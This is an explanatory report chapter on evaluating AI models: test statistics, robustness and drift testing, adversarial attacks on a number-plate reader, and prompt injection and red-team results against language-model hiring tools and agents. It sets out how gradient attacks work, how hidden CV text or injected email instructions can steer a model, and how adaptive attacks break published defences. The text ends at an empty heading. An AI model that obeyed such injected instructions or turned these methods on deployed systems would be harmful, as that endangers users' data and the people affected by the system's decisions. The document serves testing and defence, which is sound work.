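Keeping the training and test files separate isn't always enough. ISO/IEC gives the example of a model that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers. If both sets contain different recordings of the same person, the model can recognise the person instead of the accent, and its score will be too high. A plate reader has the same problem if a car that passes every morning appears in both sets, because the model may have memorised its plate. The operator should keep all photos of one car in the same set.

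The engineers can't use the test photos to adjust the model either. If they try twenty settings on those photos and keep the best one, part of its advantage is luck. They need a third set, the validation data, for such choices.

Somebody also has to establish the correct answers. Two people could read each plate independently, and a third could settle their disagreements. If 1% of the answers are still wrong, even a perfect model will score about 99%.

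### Precision, recall and F1

Plain accuracy works well for reading plates, but it can be useless for rare events, as with the hiring tool that rejects everybody. Suppose the operator also wants a model that flags altered plates, and 100 of 10,000 passing cars have altered plates. Detector A never flags a car, while detector B flags 160, half of them correctly. Both are 99% accurate, even though A misses every altered plate and B catches 80.

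| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered plates flagged (true positives, TP) | 0 | 80 |
| Ordinary plates flagged (false positives, FP) | 0 | 80 |
| Altered plates missed (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 20 |
| Ordinary plates left alone (true negatives, TN) | 9,900 | 9,820 |
| **Accuracy** | **99%** | **99%** |

Both detectors have the same accuracy, but only B is of any use. Three other metrics show the difference:

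precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 50% for detector B. Recall is the share of altered plates that the detector finds, which is 80% for B. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, which is about 0.62 for B and 0 for A. Detector A's precision is undefined because it never flags anything.

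F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the operator. If checking a flagged photo takes ten seconds and a missed plate costs a €30 toll, recall matters more.

Precision also depends on how common the event is. Suppose the supplier tests detector B on 5,000 altered and 5,000 ordinary plates. At the same rates as before, it finds 4,000 altered plates and wrongly flags about 40 ordinary ones, so its precision is 99%. The supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, even though half the flags on the operator's motorway, where altered plates are rarer, would be wrong. A buyer should ask how common the event was in the test data.

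### Subgroups, uncertainty and the threshold

Suppose the plate reader gets 940 of 1,000 test photos right. The overall accuracy of 94% can hide a weak subgroup:

| Plates | Photos | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 900 | 864 | 96% |
| Polish | 100 | 76 | 76% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **940** | **94%** |

The operator should choose the subgroups before the test. If it checks fifty of them afterwards, a few will probably look bad by chance.

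Another 1,000 photos would give a slightly different result, so the operator also needs a measure of uncertainty. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of photos, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.94 and n = 1,000, the centre is 93.8% and the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 92.4% to 95.3%. If the operator repeated the test many times with new photos, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

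For the 100 Polish plates alone, the interval runs from 67% to 83%. The model is clearly worse on these plates, but the operator would need more photos to know how much worse.

If the threshold is 93%, the measured 94% is above it but the lower end of the interval isn't. The operator has to decide before the test which of the two figures must reach the threshold. Because errors can lead to wrong bills, the lower end is the safer choice. Using it also gives the supplier a reason to test more photos, because 9,400 correct out of 10,000 would narrow the interval to between 93.5% and 94.4%.

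*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of simple questions, found that many models could solve at least one question in each of its 136 groups. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because the Wilson interval for 136 out of 136 starts at 97.3%.

The interval only accounts for random sampling error. If the operator took all its photos in July, no formula can correct for the lack of photos with snow. The calculation also assumes that the photos are independent, but 1,000 photos of the same 50 cars are not, and they contain much less information than photos of 1,000 different cars.

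### Testing with disturbed inputs

An accuracy test on representative photos includes some bad weather, but often too little to show how it affects accuracy. A perturbation test deliberately disturbs the inputs and measures the effect. ISO and IEC cover this in the 24029 series on neural networks, the type of model behind most image and language systems. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) is the draft of part 3, on statistical methods. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to a catalogue entry with the same title.

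#### Choosing the disturbances

The draft describes two ways to find relevant disturbances. The operator can break down the conditions of use, for example into weather, lighting and the state of the camera. It can also start from failures in the field. The wrong bills that drivers complained about last year are a good source, and may point to causes nobody would have thought of, such as a bicycle rack that covers half the plate.

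The operator then sets severity levels, because light and heavy blur can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. The operator should base these levels on the blur it measures in its own photos. The blur must not change the correct answer, so a photo doesn't belong in the test if people can no longer read the plate. The operator may still want to check that the model returns no reading for such a photo.

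ISO/IEC requires testing each disturbance separately where possible, and also testing meaningful combinations. A system may perform much worse in rain at night than expected from its separate results for rain and for darkness.

#### Measuring the loss

The testers run the model on the clean photos and then on the disturbed versions of the same photos. The relative performance loss is:

relative loss = (clean performance − disturbed performance) / clean performance × 100%

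The operator compares this with a tolerance for each level. The draft requires the organisation to set the threshold before the assessment and to base it on the task and the use case. It gives no figures and, as Tamponi and colleagues expected, covers only neural networks.

These are invented results for the plate reader:

| Blur | Accuracy | Relative loss | Tolerance | Result | Wrong readings per 10,000 |
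|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | – | – | – | 200 |
| Light | 97.5% | 0.5% | 1% | Pass | 250 |
| Medium | 93.1% | 5.0% | 6% | Pass | 690 |
| Heavy | 73.5% | 25.0% | 20% | Fail | 2,650 |

The last column shows a weakness of the formula. At medium blur the model makes more than three times as many errors as on clean photos, yet the relative loss is only 5%. For a very accurate model, it makes sense to limit the number of errors too. A poor model can also have a small relative loss, since a fall from 60% to 59% is a loss of only 1.7%. The operator therefore needs to set a minimum accuracy as well as a tolerance.

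#### Counting changed answers

A test that takes less work checks only whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For example, the hiring company could add a few typing errors to each CV and calculate the failure rate, which is the share of CVs whose scores move by more than two points. Nobody has to label the CVs first. The Spanish agency's test with random word changes works this way.

However, a model that misreads a plate the same way in the clean and disturbed photos passes, because its answer hasn't changed. This kind of test can supplement an accuracy test but can't replace one.

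### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) divides robustness tests into three families and notes that testers usually combine them.

| Family | What the tester does | What the result can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Runs the model on many inputs and calculates a metric | An estimate for inputs like those in the test | Collecting and labelling data |
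| Formal | Analyses the model mathematically | A proof for every input in a defined region, or an input that breaks the rule | Computing power and specialist work, sometimes with no answer at the end |
| Empirical | Tries the system in real situations and relies partly on expert judgement | Whether it behaves acceptably in those situations | Staff and time, and another team may reach a different verdict |

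#### What a proof covers

Nobody can test every possible image. Even a small colour image of 100 by 30 pixels has 9,000 colour values, each with 256 possible settings, so the number of possible images has more than 21,000 digits.

Formal methods avoid this problem by reasoning about a whole region of inputs at once. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), part 2 of the series, describes three steps: writing an exact mathematical model of the network, stating the requirement mathematically, and checking it with a tool such as a solver. The requirement could be that the network's output for a particular photo stays the same if every pixel becomes up to 5% brighter or darker. The tool finds a proof or a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

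Like the Spanish agency's test, such a proof is local, so it doesn't cover the next car. Global proofs cover all possible inputs, but they are harder to set up because somebody has to define which inputs are valid. That is feasible for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs have clear physical meanings, but much harder for photos, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

Formal methods can also be hard to apply to large networks. ISO/IEC highlights transformers, the design behind most language models, because the part that relates words to each other is especially hard to verify. A useful proof is therefore more realistic for a small plate reader than for a hiring tool built on a large language model.

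The proof applies only to the exact network the tester analysed. If the operator later moves the model to a cheaper chip that rounds numbers more coarsely, the model may behave differently. The draft of part 3 recommends statistical tests after such a move.

#### What 3,000 passes show

The draft of part 3 states plainly that statistical methods are "not sound", meaning that they give no guarantee. They can still put a limit on the failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of disturbed inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of three:

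upper limit with 95% confidence ≈ 3 / n

If the plate reader passes 3,000 random perturbations without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 0.1%. With one failure, that upper limit rises to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 tests without a failure.

For an operator that reads a million plates a month, 0.1% is still 1,000 wrong bills a month. The limit also applies only to disturbances drawn the same way as those in the test. If the testers chose blur at random between light and medium, 3,000 passes don't show how the system handles heavy blur or fog. If they disturbed one photo 3,000 times, the result covers only the car in that photo. An attacker doesn't choose disturbances at random, so worst-case attacks need a different test.

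#### Adding a field trial

An empirical test can reveal disturbances that nobody thought to simulate. The operator could run the new plate reader alongside the old one for a month, without using the new one for billing, and have experienced staff review the cases where the two disagree. They might notice that low sun makes one camera useless for twenty minutes every evening. The operator can then add low sun to its statistical test, which another team can repeat.

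Some tests already exist for particular uses. AI Standards Hub lists IEEE 3129-2023, which specifies tests for image recognition services and covers both interference and adversarial attacks.

### How much do real models lose?

#### Road cameras in bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five models to find cars, buses, trucks and people in 12,424 street photos taken on clear days. They then tested the models in fog, rain, snow and darkness without further training. The metric, mean average precision, combines precision and recall for each kind of object and averages the results.

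All conditions together, the least robust model kept about 69% of its clear-weather performance. The largest relative loss was 62.90%, at night.

These losses may overstate the effect of the weather. The clear photos came from one dataset and the others from another, so the cameras and streets changed too. The night photos also contained only 22 trucks, which account for a quarter of the night score because the metric weights the four kinds of object equally. A better test would photograph the same streets in both conditions, or disturb the clear photos as in the blur test above. Still, different streets alone seem unlikely to explain a loss of more than 60%.

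A model's robustness can depend heavily on how severe the disturbance is. In *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026), four models for detecting road-surface hazards kept 90% to 100% of their performance in light rain but only 24% to 31% in heavy rain. A supplier's claim to have "tested in rain" could refer to either condition. The best model kept 98% at dusk and 37% in severe darkness, so testers can't estimate the loss at night by extrapolating from the loss at dusk.

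The study also tested software that brightens dark images. It helped some models at night but made all four worse at dusk, by 16.1% to 30.7%. An operator that adds such software should repeat the test at every light level, including those where the model had no problem before.

#### Language models and typing errors

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changes the questions in established benchmarks in ways that should leave the answers the same. A language model checked samples of the changed questions, as did three human experts for the riskiest changes. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the changed question still contained everything needed to answer it.

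They tested eight models. This table gives the percentage points of accuracy that three of them lost on six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words: typing errors, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding: extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
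| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change in its group, averaged over the benchmarks, so an ordinary typing error usually does less damage. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look worse. The pattern is still useful for designing tests, because Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing from paraphrasing but more than 20 points from padding. A company that tested it only with paraphrases would have called it robust.

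Romanou and colleagues also tested one small model with two changes applied in a row. Some pairs lowered its performance by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone, and the order of the changes affected the result.

The effect of typing errors also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested three families of models with error rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. One family's score on multi-step maths problems fell from about 40 to about 27 at the highest rate, a relative loss of about a third. On a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the same family's score hardly changed at the 10% rate. Few applicants make typing errors at a rate of 70%, so the hiring company should give most weight to the results at 10%.

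#### Do disturbances change which model is best?

A buyer who only wants to choose between models might not care about a loss of accuracy if the best model stays the best. Evidence on whether rankings hold is mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of six models in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared 34 models on paraphrased questions and found that most lost accuracy but the ranking stayed largely the same.

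The two results are compatible. Romanou and colleagues counted any change in the order, even two neighbours swapping places, and they included padding, which disrupted the rankings most. Paraphrasing seems to disrupt them less. A clean benchmark can probably separate a strong model from a weak one, but not two models whose scores are a point apart.

#### Being right every time

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models newer than those in *Brittlebench* on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. They asked each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers in a row.

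| Model | Single answer correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some of the variants have a different correct answer, so they aren't perturbations in the strict sense. The benchmark also contains only questions that earlier models had sometimes got wrong, so the scores don't indicate everyday accuracy. The gap between the columns is still informative. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on single answers but more than 29 points apart when every answer has to be right.

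If errors fell at random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because it tends to fail on the same few questions each time. Such errors are easier to find in testing and to work around. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

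The hiring company should therefore run each CV several times, both unchanged and with small disturbances. An applicant ranked 40th on one run and 60th on the next has a reasonable complaint, even if the tool is very accurate on average.

### Drift after release

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, such as a new typeface for number plates, or in the correct answers to them.

The simplest kind is a change in the mix of inputs. In the example above, the plate reader correctly read 96% of Dutch plates and 76% of Polish plates, and 10% of the plates were Polish. If a new logistics centre raises the Polish share to 30%, overall accuracy falls from 94% to 90%, even though the model reads each kind of plate as well as before.

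Other drift changes the correct answer while the inputs look the same. Suppose a new law requires welders to hold an additional qualification. The next day's CVs look like those from the day before, but the hiring tool still gives high rankings to some people who can no longer legally do the job.

#### Monitoring without correct answers

The easiest monitoring to run tracks the inputs and the model's confidence. It can run on every photo because it doesn't require the correct reading. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a monitor for driver-assistance systems that gave the camera a health score and raised a warning when the score fell below 0.8. The study counted a 20% relative loss in an object detector's performance as a failure. For seven kinds of image degradation that caused a failure, the monitor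 raised the warning before the failure occurred.

The margin was largest for image compression, snow, haze and a partly covered lens, and smallest for motion blur. The small margin for motion blur is a drawback for the motorway operator, because its cameras shake whenever a lorry passes.

Confidence scores are useful only if they match how often the model is correct. About 90% of the readings given 90% confidence should be right. Mahin and colleagues checked this match as well as accuracy, because a model's confidence can stay high in fog while it makes more mistakes. If the plate reader misreads a blurred 8 as a B with 97% confidence, a low-confidence alarm won't go off.

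Input monitoring would detect the increase in Polish plates, as long as someone tracks which countries the plates come from, but it can't detect the new rule for welders.

#### Checking a sample

To detect every kind of drift, someone has to compare a sample of outputs with the correct answers. The ISO/IEC draft of part 3 requires organisations to collect representative data regularly during operation and test the model against the original thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk. If the model keeps learning, they must test it on both the old and the new kind of data, because a plate reader that learns a new typeface could lose the ability to read the old one, which will remain on the road for years.

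The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real drop in accuracy from chance. Suppose the plate reader's accuracy was 98% at release and a monthly check finds 96%. With 100 photos, the 95% confidence interval runs from 90.2% to 98.4%, so the drop could easily be chance. With 1,000 photos, it runs from 94.6% to 97.0%, and the operator can be fairly sure that accuracy has changed. A slow decline in a small group, such as Polish plates at one camera, would take longer to show up unless the operator checks more photos from that group.

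The company that notices the drift often can't fix it. AESIA advises providers of high-risk systems to give their customers dashboards showing the robustness metrics and a way to report problems. It expects customers to train their staff to recognise a decline. For the hiring tool, that means a recruiter has to read some of the CVs the tool ranked low, because an overlooked applicant is unlikely to find out and complain.

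## Testing against deliberate attack

Testing with random disturbances can show how often a model fails by accident, but an attacker chooses disturbances to cause failure. In an adversarial test, the testers search for inputs that make the model fail, as an attacker would, and count how often they find one.

### How it differs from a penetration test

A penetration tester tries to get into a system without having been given access. On the motorway operator's servers, the tester might guess an administrator's password or exploit a bug in the software that opens image files. An operator that commissions such a test has good evidence that it meets control 8.29 of ISO/IEC 27002, which covers security testing.

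The driver with a sticker on his number plate attacks the model without breaking into any system. The camera sends the model an ordinary photo, which correctly passes every access check because it has the right format and comes from a trusted device. The flaw is in the model, which learned in training to read certain patterns of pixels as the letter B when no person would.

The two kinds of test also call for different skills. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best attacks on computer systems are mostly devised by people, with software as an aid. For image models, however, researchers found that simple algorithms needing little computation beat people by a wide margin. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for automating such attacks, reports that experts typically consider defences against adversarial examples much easier to break than traditional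 security systems. A skilled penetration tester who has never worked with machine learning could therefore miss a weakness that a short script would find.

### The threat model

Before the test, somebody has to write down the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. These are two possible threat models for the report's running examples:

| | Driver with a sticker | Applicant with hidden text |
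|---|---|---|
| Knows | Which plate reader the operator uses | The job advert, and which hiring tool the employer uses |
| Can change | Up to 5% of the plate's surface, as long as people can still read it | Any text in her own CV that people can't see |
| Wants | Any wrong reading, so that the bill goes elsewhere | A place in the top 50 |

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal values. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see the outputs. Some of them see the model's confidence scores, and others see only its final answer.

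The driver is a black-box attacker, and a poorly informed one, since he learns the result only when a bill arrives or doesn't. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual practice in security, which is to assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. For the plate reader, that means testing against somebody who knows every number in its model. Designs leak, and a former employee of the supplier may already have a copy of the model. A test with a well-informed attacker also measures the strength of the defence, whereas the driver's attack might fail only because he knows too little.

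The difficulty of an attack also depends on its goal. A driver who wants his neighbour to get the bill needs one particular wrong reading, which is harder to achieve than just any wrong reading.

### The worst case as a formula

A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. Training lowers the loss by changing the model. An attacker leaves the model alone and raises the loss by changing the input:

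worst-case loss = max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, δ is the change, f(x + δ) is the model's output for the changed input, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss. The condition on the right limits the change to each feature of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, to at most ε, the attacker's budget. "Max" selects the highest loss that any change within that budget can cause, whereas a random disturbance test estimates how the model performs under typical changes.

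A toy model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose it distinguishes 8 from B by the darkness of three spots in the picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃

A score above zero means 8, and a score below zero means B. For a photo with the values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the model correctly classifies it as an 8.

To lower the score, the attacker makes the first and third spots lighter and the second darker. If each changes by ε, the score falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε.

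| Budget ε | Worst-case values | Score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.60 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.10 | B |

The reading can flip only if 3.5ε is more than 0.6, which means a budget above about 0.17.

At a budget of 0.175, an attacker who knows the weights succeeds every time. Random changes within the same budget flip the reading only about once in 130,000 tries, because all three spots have to move in the right direction by almost the full amount. The model would almost certainly pass 3,000 random tests without a failure.

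Real images make the attacker's job easier because they have far more features. If a linear model for a picture with 9,000 colour values had weights that averaged 0.01 in size, changing every value by 2/255 of the scale could lower the score by about 0.71 (9,000 × 0.01 × 2/255). That would turn a score of 0.6 negative, and a person looking at the picture would not notice the change.

### One-step and iterated gradient attacks

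In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on all the others, so the attacker can't work it out just by looking at the weights. But the attacker can use much the same calculation as training does to find the gradient of the loss, which shows how quickly the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes.

The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

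x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

For the toy model, this gives exactly the worst-case values in the table. A neural network is not linear, so the best direction changes along the way, and one big step often misses the worst case.

The iterated attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step takes a feature outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the edge:

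next x = clip(x + α × sign(gradient of the loss))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" means moving values back within ε of the original. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, sets ε to 8/255 and α to 2/255 by default, and runs 100 iterations. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, each colour value can therefore change by at most 8, in steps of 2. Four steps are enough to reach that limit, and the attack can use the other 96 to search for a more damaging combination of changes.

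Gradient attacks can also fail for technical reasons. If the plate reader rounds its inputs before processing them, the gradient may be zero everywhere, which gives the attack no direction to follow. The model looks robust, but a black-box attacker who tries different inputs may still fool it. *Auto-ART* therefore runs checks before the main test, one of which compares white-box with black-box results. The black-box attack uses less information and shouldn't do better, so if it does, the testers should distrust their gradient attack.

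Small changes to every pixel are also the wrong threat for the motorway operator to test, because a driver can't edit the photo but can put a sticker on the plate. The sticker changes a small area a lot, and it has to work in sunshine, in rain and from several angles. A model that resists small changes everywhere may still misread a plate with a sticker on it. In a related finding, *Auto-ART* reports that testing with several mathematical measures of change exposes worst cases that testing with only one misses.

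### Certified bounds

For the toy model, nobody needs to run an attack to know what happens at a budget of 0.1. The score can't fall by more than 0.35, so it stays above zero however clever the attacker is. This is a certified bound, a proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer. For a linear model with two classes, the bound is easy to calculate:

certified budget = distance of the score from zero / sum of the sizes of the weights = 0.6 / 3.5 ≈ 0.17

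The formal methods in ISO/IEC's 24029 series are meant to provide the same kind of guarantee for neural networks, but it is much harder to get. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive value and replace a negative one with zero. As long as none of these values changes sign, the network behaves like a linear model. But large networks have millions of units, and if a change to the input can flip the sign in just 30 of them, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, each with its own formula.

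Faster methods calculate a range for each unit and pass the ranges on to the next layer. This is safe but often too pessimistic. Suppose two units both hold x, and the network's score is 0.3 plus the first unit minus the second. The score is always 0.3. But if x can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, a method that treats the units separately calculates a minimum score of 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, so it can't certify the answer even though no attack exists. In a deep network these overestimates accumulate from layer to layer, and the final range may be too wide to be useful. More exact methods track how the units depend on each other, but need far more computing.

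The result also holds only for the kind of change the proof covers. For example, a certificate for small changes to every pixel doesn't cover a sticker, which makes large changes to some of the pixels.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still gets right when testers attack them. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work.

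Suppose the operator tests the plate reader on 1,000 photos with a fixed budget:

| Result | Photos | Share of all photos |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 980 | 98% |
| Still correct under attack | 680 | 68% |
| Correct, with a proof that no attack within the budget works | 450 | 45% |

The measured robust accuracy is 68%. The true figure could be lower, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of the 680 remaining photos, but the proofs show that it can't be below 45%. Nobody knows yet whether an attack exists for the 230 photos that survived testing but have no proof.

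The attack succeeded on 300 of the 980 photos that the model had read correctly, so the attack success rate is 30.6%. Some testers also count the 20 photos that the model had misread before the attack, and divide 320 by all 1,000 photos to get 32%. A buyer can compare two suppliers' rates only if both were calculated the same way.

### How robust are the best image models?

RobustBench maintains public leaderboards of robust image models. It attacks every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, so that the results are comparable. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 entries in July 2026. These were the most robust models for small changes to every pixel:

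| Benchmark | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (photos, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Even the best model on the easiest of these tasks gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack, although people would still recognise nearly all of them.

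The newest model on the leaderboards dates from 2024, so someone may have built a better one without submitting it. Papers also continue to cite older figures. *Auto-ART*, from April 2026, describes a 2023 model with 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as state of the art, although the best leaderboard entry is more than four percentage points higher.

#### What robustness costs

Most of these models became robust through adversarial training, in which developers attack the model with altered inputs and train it to give the right answers. This tends to make the model less accurate on normal inputs. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of identical design and found average accuracy losses of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

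That can do more harm than good. Suppose the plate reader processes a million cars a month, one car in 10,000 has a sticker, and adversarial training lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary plates from 98% to 94%. The operator gets about 40,000 more wrong readings a month and prevents at most 100 successful attacks. The operator would do better to keep the accurate model and compare each photo with the vehicle register. For a face scanner at the door of a bank vault, where one successful attack could cost millions, the extra false alarms may be worth it.

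### Why weak and fixed attacks make a model look better

It is easy to overestimate a model's robust accuracy by testing it with a weak attack. A tester who uses a one-step attack, or stops after five iterations, will miss many adversarial examples.

A subtler problem is that testing against a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well a system resists new ones. Suppose the motorway operator collects 500 stickers that fooled its old plate reader, most of them brightly coloured. The supplier adds a filter that rejects photos with bright patches on the plate, and the new system catches 490 of the 500. A driver who hears about the filter then buys a grey sticker, which the filter isn't designed to catch. The operator's test only measured how well the system stops last year's attacks, which the supplier had seen before designing the filter.

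In an adaptive test, the testers study the defence, design attacks against it and revise those that fail, as the driver could. In this case they would try grey stickers on the first morning.

Nasr and colleagues applied this approach to 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences relied on wording the model's instructions more carefully. Attack success rates against these two were as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks, but above 95% for both with an adaptive attack.

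*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a similar jump in tests of defences for AI agents that browse the web. When one type of agent used a defence called SnapGuard, attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time before the researchers adapted them and 80.6% afterwards. When the same agent used another defence, DeAction, the success rate rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%, because that defence was weak to begin with.

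Some defences hold up against adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model. The standard attack succeeded in 4.2% of cases and the adaptive attack in 2.6%. This is consistent with the idea that a defence outside the model is harder to manipulate than the model itself, but the researchers tried only one handmade type of adaptive attack and call the contrast suggestive rather than conclusive.

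#### Is a standard attack ever enough?

RobustBench disagrees somewhat with the demand for adaptive tests. It argues that they take a lot of time and by definition can't be standardized, and that a good standard attack is mostly accurate if the benchmark excludes certain kinds of model. It still welcomes adaptive results, particularly where AutoAttack signals that it may have overestimated a model's robustness.

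Both sides have a point, because they use tests for different purposes. A leaderboard has to compare 186 models on the same terms, and a standard attack does that. A company that wants to know whether its own plate reader will withstand determined drivers needs the adaptive test, because it has only one system to test and has probably added filters and checks that no benchmark covers.

### Prompt injection

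Prompt injection is a weakness specific to language models, in which the model follows a third party's hidden instructions as if they came from the user. For example, a hiring tool built on a language model receives both the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV as text, and the model has to distinguish the parts it should obey from those it should only read.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's rules. For example, a recruiter might try to trick the hiring tool into revealing another employer's data.

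The damage from prompt injection depends on what the system can do. An attack on a tool that only ranks CVs can produce a bad ranking, but an agent that also reads the company's email and sends messages could be made to pass confidential data to a stranger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that an attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

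Gradient attacks work less well on language models because words, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed by small amounts. Nasr and colleagues find current gradient methods unreliable for these models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text, whether people or other AI models write them.

### Red-team tests

Red teams, which can consist of people or AI systems, work within agreed limits to find any way to make the system misbehave. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that red teams imitate how attackers think, so they also find gaps in processes and staff behaviour, which ordinary security checks can miss.

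These tests usually produce an attack success rate. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this rate can change from one session to the next, so testers should repeat the exercise. The attacks also have to suit the application. If a red team attacks a hiring tool with questions about banking, a low success rate is weak evidence that the tool can resist attack.

#### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

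The number of successful attacks grew at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so the participants were not running out of ideas when it ended. More capable models weren't reliably more robust, so an employer can't assume that the model with the best exam results will also resist manipulation.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more about each conversation than most real attackers would. That seems too optimistic, since a more skilled attacker with the same knowledge could do better.

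#### Counting attempts or scenarios

For its tests of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a fixed benchmark built from attacks in such competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded with a probability of 1.0%. It also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan, the company that runs the competitions. The attacker had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and it got 200 attempts at each one:

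| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Stronger version | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger version, with extra safeguards | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The safeguards stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they fully protected only two more scenarios. Which column matters depends on how often the attacker can try. A driver gets one attempt per trip, and every failure leaves a photo of his sticker, so the operator should look mainly at attempts. The employer should look at scenarios, because an applicant who can get a trial account for the hiring tool can test 200 versions of her CV at home and submit the best one.

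Without the extra safeguards, every successful attack by the stronger version came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safety filter flags a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This suggests that the newer model resists these attacks well, though the filter may have sent the most dangerous requests to the older one. Testers should therefore attack the complete system. A company that tested only the newer model would have reported an attack success rate of zero, even though attacks on the full product succeeded more than half the time.

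#### Stronger attackers

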